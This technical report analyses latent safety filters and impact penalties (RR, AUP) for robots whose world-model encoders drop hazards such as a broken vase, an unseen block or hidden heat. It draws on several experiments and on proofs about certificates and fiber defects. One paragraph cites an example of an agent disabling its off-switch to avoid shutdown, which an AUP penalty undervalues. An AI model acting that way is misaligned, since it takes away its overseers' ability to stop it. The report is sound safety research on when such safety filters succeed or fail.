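Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration rather than trying to fix the color model's predictions. This method uses known failures to set a filter's threshold so that the filter accepts a new failure with at most a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones. With that probability set at 12%, the color filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow any movement below 24%.

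| Filter after calibration | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Color images | 14% | 18% |
| Color images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters allowed pouring in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. But the color filter did so by blocking most pours, including 82% of the harmless ones from an empty bottle. Calibration made the overconfident filter cautious without helping it tell the two bottles apart. An impact penalty without labels has no known failures to set such a threshold from, so it may remain too permissive if its representation cannot distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones.

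### Training with a sensor the robot later lacks

In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues also trained a third model that used infrared only during training. It received only color images but had to reconstruct both the color and the infrared image from its latent state. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera.

The extra training did not make temperature visible in the color images, whose normalized mutual information with the failure label was 0.15, no better than before. The filter also took over earlier than the one with infrared, at an average intensity of 0.522 instead of 0.695, and at less consistent temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not detect when lifting was necessary. The experiment could not show whether the improvement came from better latent states or from better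 predictions of the effects of actions.

The vase robot that learned from observed returns had a similar limitation, since it took the detour even when the vase was already broken. In both cases, the robot can learn a useful general habit from information available only in training, but that information doesn't enable it to respond to the present situation.

The color model and this third model had the same inputs and the same source of failure labels, but only the third had to reconstruct infrared images. So a detailed training signal about temperature helped in a way that the safe-or-failed labels alone had not. This is encouraging for impact penalties, because an infrared image is not a label of harm. But Kim and colleagues chose an infrared camera because they already knew that temperature mattered.

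### A block the encoder dropped

In the wax task, the camera provided too little information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* studies a hazard that is plainly visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a U-shaped maze and placed a block at a random position in each episode. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity along with two consecutive camera images, and only the images showed the block.

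Each action was a series of five pushes. If the filter rejected an action, the ball braked instead. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

To compare encoders, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. In the vase example, suppose a robot logs 70 trips into the passage that break a vase, 30 trips into the passage after the vase was already broken, and 100 harmless trips to C. A position-only encoder puts all the passage trips in one cell, so 30 of the 130 safe trips share a cell with a hazardous one, and the overlap is about 0.23. An encoder that records the vase's condition puts the safe and hazardous passage trips in different cells, so its overlap is zero.

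Mootz and colleagues proved that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the log. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in it, and it achieves the minimum by refusing only those cells. A trained classifier can do better by distinguishing cases within a cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing encoders but doesn't limit every filter. Computing the overlap requires only labeled records, while computing the fiber defect, which measures how much safety varies within a fiber, requires the true state.

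The experiment compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first filter trained a classifier on the planner's existing latent state and left the encoder unchanged. The second used the latent state of a world model trained on the labels as well as its usual objectives. The third used a separate encoder trained only for safety, while the planner kept its own. Conformal calibration set all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

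| Latent state the filter uses | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Trained jointly with labels | 0.94–0.96 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The scene pairs are the most direct test of whether an encoder kept information about the block's position. The two scenes in each of the 600 pairs had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different place, which made the action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separated a pair if it rejected the action in the dangerous scene and accepted it in the safe one. The filter on the planner's latent state separated none of the pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it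 in both in 116. The planner's latent states for the two scenes in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than its latent states for dangerous scenes from different pairs. For practical purposes, the encoder had merged a harmful situation with a harmless one, which is the condition that the proof about merged states requires.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, designed the planner's model to predict its next latent state and to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. Neither objective uses the task reward. Their guarantee for the second objective covers only features that actions can change, so it does not cover the block, which the ball cannot move. Training an encoder without the task reward is therefore not enough to make it keep a hazard.

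The result also suggests that a workable model need not represent serious dangers. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals even though the model's latent state barely encoded the block. However, 11% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting it.

This omission was not visible in the overall error rate. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted only 1.8% of all hazards, as calibration required, but it accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. Average damage could likewise be low in a test of an impact penalty even if the penalty regularly missed one kind of harm, so experimenters need to report results for each kind.

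### Why a separate encoder did better

Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed little. The joint encoder received the same images and labels as the separate encoder but distinguished only 10% of the scene pairs. The labels may have had to compete with the model's other objectives. Mootz and colleagues gave the label objective a single fixed weight, and a larger one might have preserved more information about the block. The separate encoder also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training it separately.

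The filter that used the separate encoder gave the best compromise between avoiding contact and reaching the goal. With it, 7% of episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 4% for the filter on the planner's latent state, 1% for the joint filter, and 48% with no filter. The latent-state and joint filters avoided contact partly by stopping the ball, which left it short of the goal in more than 60% of the episodes where the goal was reachable.

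These results all come from one maze and one type of world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's encoder and the joint encoder only once each. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from three simulated tasks, one with a humanoid placing an apple in a bowl and two with a car avoiding obstacles. On each task, it compared filters using six existing encoders, first left unchanged and then retrained on the safety objective. Retraining reduced violations in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

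Here, too, the filters often became more cautious. In one driving task, retraining lowered the success rate for five of the six encoders. With the R3M encoder, average violations per episode fell from about 73 to 49, but the success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Retraining also changed the latent states, so the world model trained on the old ones no longer worked. Tabbara and colleagues had to judge each action from the current latent state, without predicting the next one. Keeping the planner's encoder separate prevents retraining from breaking the planner's world model.

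### Hazards that disappear during prediction

Information about a hazard can be present in the encoded state and still fade from the model's predictions. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator study that used a probe to detect obstacles ahead from the model's latent state. The probe's score was the chance that it would rank a scene with an obstacle above one without, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.85 when the latent state came from a current image, and 0.71 after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead without new images.

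The planner relied on these predictions and avoided obstacles only when the system also gave it their coordinates. The model made several predictions of each step and treated disagreement between them as a warning of uncertainty. But the obstacle disappeared from all of the predictions, so disagreement distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones no better than chance (0.52).

Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model. They also trained the probe on latent states from real images, so some of the decline may reflect the probe's difficulty with predicted states. Tabbara and colleagues found a related problem with R3M in the humanoid task. Without retraining, the R3M filter averaged 1.88 violations per episode when it evaluated actions from the current latent state and 8.14 when it used the predicted next state. The pattern reversed with another encoder, DINO, whose world model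 made more accurate predictions.

The same loss would weaken an impact penalty. If the model loses information about a vase as it predicts further ahead, its predicted futures with and without the vase breaking become more alike, and the penalty shrinks. Inaction rollouts would be especially prone to this problem.

One response is to make the filter more cautious when its predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next observation, and judge safety by the worst latent state within the recent range of error. When a simulated car entered a slippery area, this filter intervened early enough to prevent a collision that other filters did not. But the method responds only to errors that appear in the latent state. In the maze, the planner's latent state would probably reveal the block only when the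 ball hit it and stopped short of its predicted position.

### What a second encoder could add to a penalty

These experiments suggest a practical test for an impact penalty. A designer worried about vases can photograph the same room with a whole vase and with a broken one, leaving everything else unchanged, and compare the encoder's latent states. If they are nearly identical, the designer can train a second encoder on the original images to tell the two cases apart. If the second encoder succeeds, the first one dropped information that the camera had captured. If it fails after careful training, the camera probably never captured the difference, and the robot needs another sensor or a better view.

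A second encoder can therefore recover the block in the maze, but not the temperature of the wax. Even when the images contain the hazard, something has to make the second encoder keep it, as the safety labels did in the maze. Similar labels would help with a vase that a designer has identified, but they are missing for the unnamed harms that motivate impact penalties.

A penalty also requires more from a second encoder than the maze filter did. The filter only had to classify the next action, with braking available as an alternative. RR and AUP depend on what the agent could do over many steps, and an encoder that keeps only the hazard may discard information needed to predict this.

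Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *AnySafe* with a filter that lets a user specify a hazard with an image. The filter measures how similar the robot's latent state is to the image's. Similarity in the original latent space was a poor guide to danger, so they trained a projection of the latent state to make similarity reflect distance from the hazard. In a simulated driving task, this raised the filter's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states, from 0.755 to 0.942.

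The projection kept the car's position but dropped its heading, which the filter needs in order to predict where the car will go. When the filter used the projection only to measure similarity and kept the full latent state for everything else, its fallback policy stayed safe from 92.4% of safe starting points. That figure fell to 50.4% when the projected state replaced the full one.

A penalty could avoid this loss by using both encoders' outputs. In the vase example, one encoder could supply the robot's position and the other the vase's condition, which together restore all six states. The RR penalty for the passage would again be 0.5, provided the model also learned from the combined description that using the passage breaks the vase.

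## How much harm can hide among merged states

A second encoder can restore a hazard the designer knows about, but the combined description will still merge some true states. The proof about merged states shows that a latent penalty is the same for all of them, but not how far that penalty can be from the correct value. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz and colleagues, October 2026) answers the corresponding question for robot safety. An encoder that loses information can still support a guarantee in some cases, while in others no guarantee is possible. Which case applies depends mostly on how the omitted part of the world behaves over time.

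### Certificates and the fiber defect

The analysis starts from a safety function $h$ that scores each true state $x$. A state is safe if its score is zero or more, and a higher score means it is further from danger. For a cart on a track that extends 2 meters to either side of its center, Mootz and colleagues use $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position in meters. The score is 1 at the center and 0 at either end.

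A robot that has only latent states cannot compute $h$, but it can compute some function $g$ of the latent state. This function is a certificate if it never overstates true safety:

$$g(\phi(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x.$$

Reachable states are those the system can get to from its starting conditions under its controller. If a certificate $g$ is zero or more, the true state is safe. Since $g$ has one value per fiber, that value cannot be higher than the safety of the worst reachable state in the fiber.

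Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, handle this problem with the strict rule described earlier, which excludes every latent state whose fiber contains an unsafe state. Mootz and colleagues replace the rule with a quantity. They pick a reference state $x_z$ in each fiber and define the fiber defect as the furthest that safety can fall below the reference within the fiber:

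$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big],$$

where $x$ runs over the reachable states in the fiber of $z$.

Suppose a fiber holds three reachable states with safety scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The defect is 0.7 if the first is the reference and 0.3 if the second is. If $g$ equals the reference state's score, $g - D$ is 0.2 in both cases, the score of the worst state. The defect never exceeds the spread of scores in the fiber, here 0.7. The spread does not depend on $g$, so a designer can use it to compare encoders before choosing a certificate.

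The defect is informative only if $h$ is graded. If $h$ is a yes-or-no safety label, the defect equals 1 whenever any fiber contains both safe and unsafe states. Mootz and colleagues note this in their maze study, and for that reason they measured overlap there instead.

### A hidden variable that no monitor can detect

The impossibility result uses the two-variable system mentioned earlier, in which the encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$:

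$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = c\,x_2 + u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1.$$

The left-hand sides are rates of change, and $u$ is the controller's action. The hidden variable settles if $a$ is positive and grows by itself if $a$ is negative. Safety is $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$, where $\ell$ sets how harmful the hidden variable is.

Let $c = 0$, so that $x_2$ never affects $x_1$, and let $a = -1$ and $\ell = 0.5$. The controller does nothing, and two runs both start with $x_1 = 0$. The latent state stays at 0 in both runs. In the first, $x_2$ also stays at 0, so safety remains 1. In the second, $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and grows as $0.1e^t$, so safety is $1 - 0.05e^t$. Safety falls below zero after about 3 units of time and is about −1,100 after 10.

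A certificate would have to give this latent state a value below every safety score that occurs in the second run, but those scores have no lower bound. Monitoring prediction error would not reveal the failure, because the latent model predicts that $x_1$ changes at the rate $u$, which is exactly right in both runs. Recording the whole history of latent states and actions would not reveal it either, since the two histories are identical. The rule from Lutkus and colleagues remains correct here, but it certifies nothing because every fiber contains an unsafe state.

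The result depends on the variable being hidden, unstable and harmful without limit. Mootz and colleagues show that the last condition is necessary by replacing $\ell x_2$ with $\ell \tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds $\ell$. The function $g = 1 - z - \ell$ is then a certificate, even though the variable is still hidden and still growing. At $z = 0$, it guarantees a safety of at least 0.5 when $\ell = 0.5$ but only −1 when $\ell = 2$, so a finite margin can still be too large to be useful.

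### What a latent reading can guarantee

The positive theorem allows for two sources of error, the latent model's predictions and the differences within a fiber.

To limit the first, the controller must stop $g$ from falling too fast. The rate of change that the latent model predicts for $g$ must be at least $-\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, so $g$ may fall only slowly when it is near zero. Suppose the model's error in predicting how the latent state moves is at most $\eta$, and $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of latent distance. In the real system, the rate of change of $g$ is then at least $-\alpha g - L\eta$. If $g$ falls to $-L\eta/\alpha$, this lower bound is zero and $g$ cannot fall further. A margin of $\sigma = L\eta/\alpha$ therefore allows for the model error. Mootz and colleagues take this result from Lutkus and colleagues.

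The second step requires that $g$ not overstate safety at each fiber's reference state. The true state may be less safe than the reference, but only by the defect. If the system starts with $g \ge -\sigma$, then at every later time

$$h(x) \ \ge\ g(z) - D(z) \ \ge\ -(\sigma + \bar{D}),$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. The last expression is usually negative, so the designer has to require a higher latent reading to ensure that $h$ stays at zero or above. This works only if the controller can still enforce the stricter requirement.

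Mootz and colleagues work through a case with $a = 0.8$, $b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$. The visible variable stays at 0.5, the controller does nothing, and the hidden variable starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent reading $g = 1 - z$ is 0.5 throughout. The hidden variable drifts towards $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so it never exceeds 0.8, its largest starting value. With $x_2 = 0$ as the reference, the defect is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. True safety is therefore at least $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and it equals 0.1 if the hidden variable starts at 0.8. The latent model is exact here, so the bound includes no margin for model error.

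The table repeats this calculation for other values of $a$.

| $a$ | Where the hidden variable settles | Latent reading | Fiber defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or below | it grows without limit | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The latent reading is the same in every row, although the worst true state ranges from safe to arbitrarily unsafe.

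### Omitted variables that settle and omitted variables that grow

Control engineers call a system detectable if every part of its state that cannot be inferred from the measurements decays on its own. Toso and colleagues proved that a controller using only latent states can stabilize a linear system if and only if the system is detectable through the encoder. They also proved that a common way to train world models does not ensure detectability. The training rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state and keeps latent states spread out, but an encoder that drops every unstable part of the motion can still be optimal.

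Toso and colleagues tested this on a simulated cartpole, where a cart must move to keep a hinged pole upright. A standard feedback controller designed from a model trained in this way failed in all ten trials. When they trained the model to reconstruct actions instead of spreading out its latent states, the controller succeeded in all ten. A planner that searched over predicted futures succeeded with both models, so the first model's encoder had kept some information about the falling pole, but not in a form the simpler controller could use.

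A safety guarantee requires less than stabilization, because some omitted variables have no effect on safety. Mootz and colleagues call $h$ safety-detectable if it does not depend on any part of the motion that is both hidden from the encoder and growing. For linear systems, under some boundedness and non-degeneracy conditions, they prove that if $h$ is safety-detectable, every latent reading that meets the theorem's conditions guarantees true safety up to a finite margin. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists.

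Changing the controller cannot turn the second case into the first. Two states with the same latent history receive the same actions, even from a controller with memory, so in a linear system the actions cancel out of the difference between them. The difference then grows as it would with no controller. A designer can therefore check for the problem before training a controller, using only the dynamics, the encoder and $h$.

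Nonlinear systems have a one-way version of this result. The hidden variables always stay within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero if they start within $V_0$ of zero, the dynamics pull them together at a rate of at least $a$, and the visible part of the system pushes them at a rate of at most $\kappa$. The defect is therefore finite, but the resulting upper bound on it can be very loose. In the example with $a = 0.8$, the bound is 1.425 and the actual defect is 0.4, so a designer who relied on the bound could guarantee a safety of only −0.925 instead of 0.1.

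### The cartpole experiments

Mootz and colleagues first built a cartpole that no certificate can cover. Their encoder kept the pole's angle and rotation speed and dropped the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so a controller can balance the pole without them. In two runs, the pole started at the same slight tilt. In the first, the cart started at rest in the center. In the second, it started 1.5 meters from the center, moving at 0.5 meters per second. The latent states and prediction errors were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 seconds in the first run and 1.8 seconds in the second.

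Mootz and colleagues then trained two kinds of encoder, 30 of each from matched random seeds, to compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers. The plain kind learned to predict how its latent state would change and to imitate an expert controller. The other kind had an additional loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. They excluded one plain encoder from the comparison of bounds because its controller ran the cart off the track.

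| | Plain encoders | Encoders with the position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error, range | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Latent-model error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The bound is usable if some latent reading is high enough to cover both margins. A defect of 0.803 takes up most of the range of $h$, which is 0 to 1 on the track. In the worst cases, a plain encoder gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the center and one about 1.5 meters away.

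The latent model's error did not indicate which encoders were better. It was higher on average for the encoders with the position loss, and the error ranges of the two variants overlapped, although their estimated defects did not. Both variants imitated the expert equally well. A designer who checked only prediction and task performance would have had no reason to prefer the encoders that could support a guarantee.

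The count of 29 out of 30 is for $\alpha = 4$, which is a design choice. With a smaller $\alpha$, the same model error weakens the bound more. At $\alpha = 1$, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the position loss had a usable bound. None of the plain encoders had one at any of the four values of $\alpha$ that Mootz and colleagues tried.

These bounds are also estimates, not proofs of safety, because Mootz and colleagues calculated the margins from sampled states. They don't show that the plain encoders behaved dangerously, since 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track. An encoder without a guarantee can still fail, as in one run of the excluded encoder, where the cart reached the end of the track while the latent reading was still 0.26.

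The encoders took the exact physical state as input, not camera images, and the designers already knew that the cart's position mattered. So the experiment shows that a designer can measure and repair a known omission with little effort, but it does not test omissions the designer is unaware of.

### From safety to impact penalties

Mootz and colleagues do not discuss impact penalties, so the derivation in the rest of this section is original to this report. It replaces $h$ with the penalty the agent would receive if it were computed over true states. The inequalities reverse because a high $h$ is good and a high penalty is bad.

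Let $P(s,a)$ be the RR or AUP penalty, computed on true states, for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\hat{P}(z,a)$ be the penalty the agent computes from the latent state $z$. The largest difference hidden in the fiber of $z$ is

$$\Delta(z,a) = \sup_{s} P(s,a) - \inf_{s} P(s,a),$$

where $s$ runs over the reachable states in the fiber. Suppose the latent penalty is at least as high as the true penalty for some state in the fiber. It is then at least as high as the smallest true penalty there, and no state's penalty exceeds the smallest by more than $\Delta$. For every reachable state in the fiber, therefore,

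$$P(s,a) \ \le\ \hat{P}(z,a) + \Delta(z,a).$$

In the vase example, a position-only robot at A cannot tell whether the vase is whole. The table gives the penalties for its possible first moves, computed with the same baseline and auxiliary rewards as before.

| Move from A | True penalty, vase whole | True penalty, vase already broken | Latent penalty | $\Delta$ | Upper limit on true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
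| Through the passage, RR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through the passage, AUP | 4.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| To C, RR or AUP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both passage rows, the limit equals the true penalty when the vase is whole. If the designer penalizes the robot by this limit instead of the latent penalty, the RR totals at $\beta = 1$ become −0.6 for the passage and −0.2 for the detour. The robot then takes the detour without knowing the vase's condition, so it does this even when the vase is already broken.

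The assumption that the latent penalty is high enough for at least one state can fail. In the corridor with two vases, breaking the first had an RR penalty of 0.50 over true states but only 0.33 over nine latent states. When both vases are whole, the robot's state is alone in its fiber, so $\Delta$ is zero and the entire 0.17 shortfall comes from how the encoder changed the average. Such errors require an added margin, as in the safety theorem. By the earlier bound for inaccurate models, a margin of $2\epsilon$ is enough for AUP if the estimated action values are within $\epsilon$ of the true values for at least one state in the fiber.

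The closest published idea is a general definition in Abel and colleagues' work on approximate abstraction. For any chosen function of states and actions, it allows an encoder to merge two states only if the function differs between them by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. If the function is the true impact penalty, $\Delta$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Abel and colleagues applied the definition only to functions related to the task, such as its optimal action values.

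### What fails to carry over

The main obstacle is that the designer has to know $h$. In the cartpole experiments, the designers wrote $h$ themselves and read the cart's position from the simulator. Specifying the true impact penalty requires a list of states, even though RR needs no list of harms. Outside small grids, a designer would have to calculate the penalty from some finer description of the world, such as the variables in a simulator. $\Delta$ then measures only what the encoder loses relative to that description. If the simulator also omits the vase, $\Delta$ is zero and the upper limit on the penalty is false.

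A designer who could calculate the true penalty while the robot was working would not need the latent one, so $\Delta$ is more useful during training, when a simulator can supply the true state. The designer could then reject encoders with a large $\Delta$, or add a training loss to reduce it, as the position loss did for the cart.

A safety filter that uses a certificate compares a reading with a fixed threshold, so a designer can allow for the worst defect anywhere by raising the threshold. An impact penalty has to rank actions, and adding the same worst-case margin to every action does not improve the ranking. In the vase example, adding 0.5 to the penalty for each move gives −0.6 for the one-step passage and −1.2 for the two-step detour, which makes the robot even more inclined to break the vase. The margin has to depend on the action, so the designer must know which actions might cause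 hidden damage.

The safety theorem also assumes a fixed controller, but a penalty changes the agent's policy during training, and the new policy may reach states that the designer never sampled. An agent that has learned to seek reward at a low latent penalty may even favor the unsampled states where that penalty is too low.

Even the true penalty can be a poor substitute for $h$. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. The AUP penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1, because the agent could still disable it after one no-op. The difference between staying on and shutting down, however, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their default discount. The agent has full information about the state, so a $\Delta$ of zero would not correct the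 error.

### A broken vase and a spreading fire

The impossibility theorem does not apply directly to RR or AUP because it requires unlimited harm. Reachability lies between 0 and 1, so RR does too, and $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1. For AUP with auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The true penalty therefore always has a finite upper limit, but that limit is uninformative if it equals the highest penalty possible.

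The limit on RR can also hide how large a harm has become. Suppose a building has ten rooms, and a robot can flood any of them but cannot dry them out. Each flooded room halves the number of states the robot can still reach. Compared with the undamaged building, undiscounted RR is 0.5 after one room floods, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after all ten, so the last nine rooms together add about as much as the first.

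A count of damaged rooms or objects behaves more like $h$ in the theorem. How large a margin the designer needs then depends on how the omitted damage develops.

| Damage the encoder omits | What happens afterwards | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that dries | it disappears | one puddle, for a limited time |
| A broken vase | it stays broken | one vase |
| A steady leak | it damages rooms at a constant rate | grows with time, up to the whole building |
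| A fire | it spreads faster as it grows | the same limit, reached much sooner |

The broken vase resembles the hidden variable with the $\tanh$ term. The vase never recovers, but the harm has a limit, and a designer who knows that the encoder ignores vases can allow for the loss of one. The leak resembles the case where $a$ is zero, and the fire resembles the case where $a$ is negative. In a building with 100 rooms, a leak that ruins one room an hour takes 100 hours to ruin them all, while a fire that starts in one room and doubles every hour takes less than seven. A margin that covered the loss of the building would have to apply to any action that might start a fire, which could stop a household robot from cooking.

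One remedy is to limit how long the damage can stay hidden. If a smoke alarm outside the encoder checks the building every hour and someone puts out any fire it finds, this fire cannot spread beyond two rooms. The margin then depends on the time between checks, and the designer needs to know only how fast the harm can grow in that time.

Penalties with inaction rollouts are meant to cover harm that develops later, but they discount it. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the penalty combines the differences at every future step, with less weight on later ones. If an action leads to a permanent RR loss of 0.5 that begins $k$ steps later, and the agent could have prevented it until then, the penalty is $0.5\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 100 steps, this is about 0.18. This calculation assumes that the agent's model can predict the loss, but a model that merges a room where a fire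 has started with one where it hasn't cannot do so.

Some SafeLife levels test whether an agent can anticipate lasting damage. According to *SafeLife 1.0*, these levels contain randomly changing patterns, which regrow after a disturbance, and oscillating patterns, which do not. Disturbing either kind has similar immediate effects, so an agent must look well ahead to know which damage will last. An encoder trained on what happens in the next few steps could easily merge the two kinds of damage.

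## Whether a representation can keep harms that nobody has named

Designers turned to impact penalties because nobody can list every harm in advance. But the safety encoder that recovered the block in the maze and the loss that recovered the cart's position both worked because somebody had named what was missing. Three other training aims might make an encoder keep a vase's condition without anyone mentioning vases: keeping everything the sensors record, predicting many different rewards, or keeping whatever the agent's own actions change.

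### Keeping everything the sensors record

An encoder trained to rebuild its input keeps a feature only to the extent that the feature lowers the reconstruction error, which is usually the average squared error over all pixels. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels, and breaking a vase changes 200 of them by half the brightness range. An encoder that merges whole and broken vases minimizes this error by rebuilding their average. If both are equally common, merging them adds about 0.00025 to the error, the same as being wrong by 1.6% of the brightness range at every pixel. If the vase is broken in only 1% of the images, the added error is about 25 times smaller. An encoder with limited capacity may lower the error more by storing details of the wallpaper than by storing whether the vase is broken.

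The latent state can also encode irrelevant details. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam et al., 2022) gives the example of a divided freeway. An encoder trained by reconstruction assigns a different latent state to every arrangement of cars on the far side, although those cars can never affect the agent.

Some newer models predict their own next latent state instead of pixels, so large objects no longer dominate the loss by covering more of the image, but irrelevant objects can still distract these models. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) trained one such model, LeWM, on images with two colored rectangles sliding along the edges, where they hid nothing relevant to the task. On Reacher, a task of steering a two-jointed arm, LeWM succeeded in 7% of trials, compared with a published 86% without the rectangles. On Push-T,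 where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, it succeeded in 1% instead of 96%.

A decoder trained afterwards could not recover the Reacher arm from LeWM's latent states. Byrd and colleagues suspect this task is fragile because the arm is thin and fills little of the image. If a model's latent states can leave out even the arm it is controlling, they can also leave out an object such as a vase on a shelf.

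### Predicting many rewards

A model trained to predict many rewards has to keep whatever those rewards depend on, and the earlier guarantee for AUP says which values it must get right. The difficulty is choosing the rewards. A designer who does not want to list harms might draw them at random, for example as weighted sums of pixels. Let $x$ be the image and $\hat{x}$ the best reconstruction available from the latent state. If the weights $w$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts each reward as $w \cdot \hat{x}$, the expected squared error is

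$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[(w \cdot x - w \cdot \hat{x})^2\big] = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

This is the total reconstruction error again, so a small vase counts for as little as before.

Rewards from real tasks can do better, because even one task of putting flowers in a vase makes the reward depend on the vase's condition. If 1% of the tasks in a household depend on the vase, a random sample of 100 tasks will include none of them about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 will include none about 5% of the time. But adding more tasks doesn't help with a harm that none of them involves.

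Evidence about this aim is thin, and the extra auxiliary rewards in SafeLife did not test it because they added no new goals.

### Keeping what the agent's actions change

A side effect is by definition a change the agent makes, so an encoder that kept everything the agent changes would keep every side effect its sensors could detect. The usual way to train an encoder toward this is inverse dynamics, in which a second network predicts the agent's action from the latent states before and after it.

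Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, combined this with ordinary prediction of the next latent state. They first tested it on images of dots, some of which the agent could move. The encoder used as many latent dimensions as there were independent movements under the agent's control, and it ignored a dot that wandered at random. In another test, a triangle turned at random, outside the agent's control, and a decoder rebuilt it as a blur averaged over all orientations.

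Inverse dynamics, however, only requires the latent states to contain enough information to recover the action, which can be much less than everything the action changed. In the vase example, the robot's positions before and after a move are enough to identify the move. The position-only encoder therefore recovers every action and predicts every next latent state perfectly, so training does not push it to encode the vase. If the robot instead stood still and knocked the vase over with an arm it cannot see, the broken vase would be the only trace of the action, and the encoder would have to keep it. But most side effects come from actions that leave other traces, so the encoder can omit them.

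Measurements on Push-T fit this account. Ivashkov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict physical quantities from the latent state and scored them by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On an encoder trained with inverse dynamics, the probes scored 0.993 for the agent's position but only 0.664 for the block's orientation. On one trained with LeWM's method, which spreads latent states out instead of recovering actions, they scored 0.954 and 0.931. A more flexible probe raised the orientation scores to 0.882 for inverse dynamics and 0.987 for LeWM, so the inverse dynamics encoder had kept some information about orientation that the linear probe missed.

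CF-JEPA also splits the latent state into a part that actions can change and a part that they cannot. The inverse model takes only the first part as input, and an adversarial term removes information about actions from the second. With the two rectangles present, CF-JEPA reached 48% success on Reacher, compared with 10% for inverse dynamics without the split. Without the rectangles, it reached 61%, well below LeWM's 86%.

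The split could even cause the representation to lose a vase's condition. If the vase breaks, one can infer that the robot used the passage, so the adversarial term pushes the vase's condition out of the uncontrollable part. The same action can already be inferred from the robot's position, so the controllable part doesn't need to include the vase either.

### Recovering actions over several steps

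Lamb and colleagues instead train the encoder by predicting the first action on the path between two observations several steps apart. This training rewards the vase robot's encoder for recording the vase's condition. Suppose the robot starts at A with the vase whole, makes two random moves and ends at B. It may have waited and then used the passage, used the passage and then waited, or gone through C. If the vase is still whole, the first move must have been to C. A predictor that sees only position can guess the first move correctly one time in three, while one that also sees the vase's condition can do so two times in three.

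Lamb and colleagues proved that their method recovers everything the agent controls, but they assumed that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within $D$ steps. This assumption excludes irreversible damage. The vase robot shows that the method can still work when the assumption fails, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

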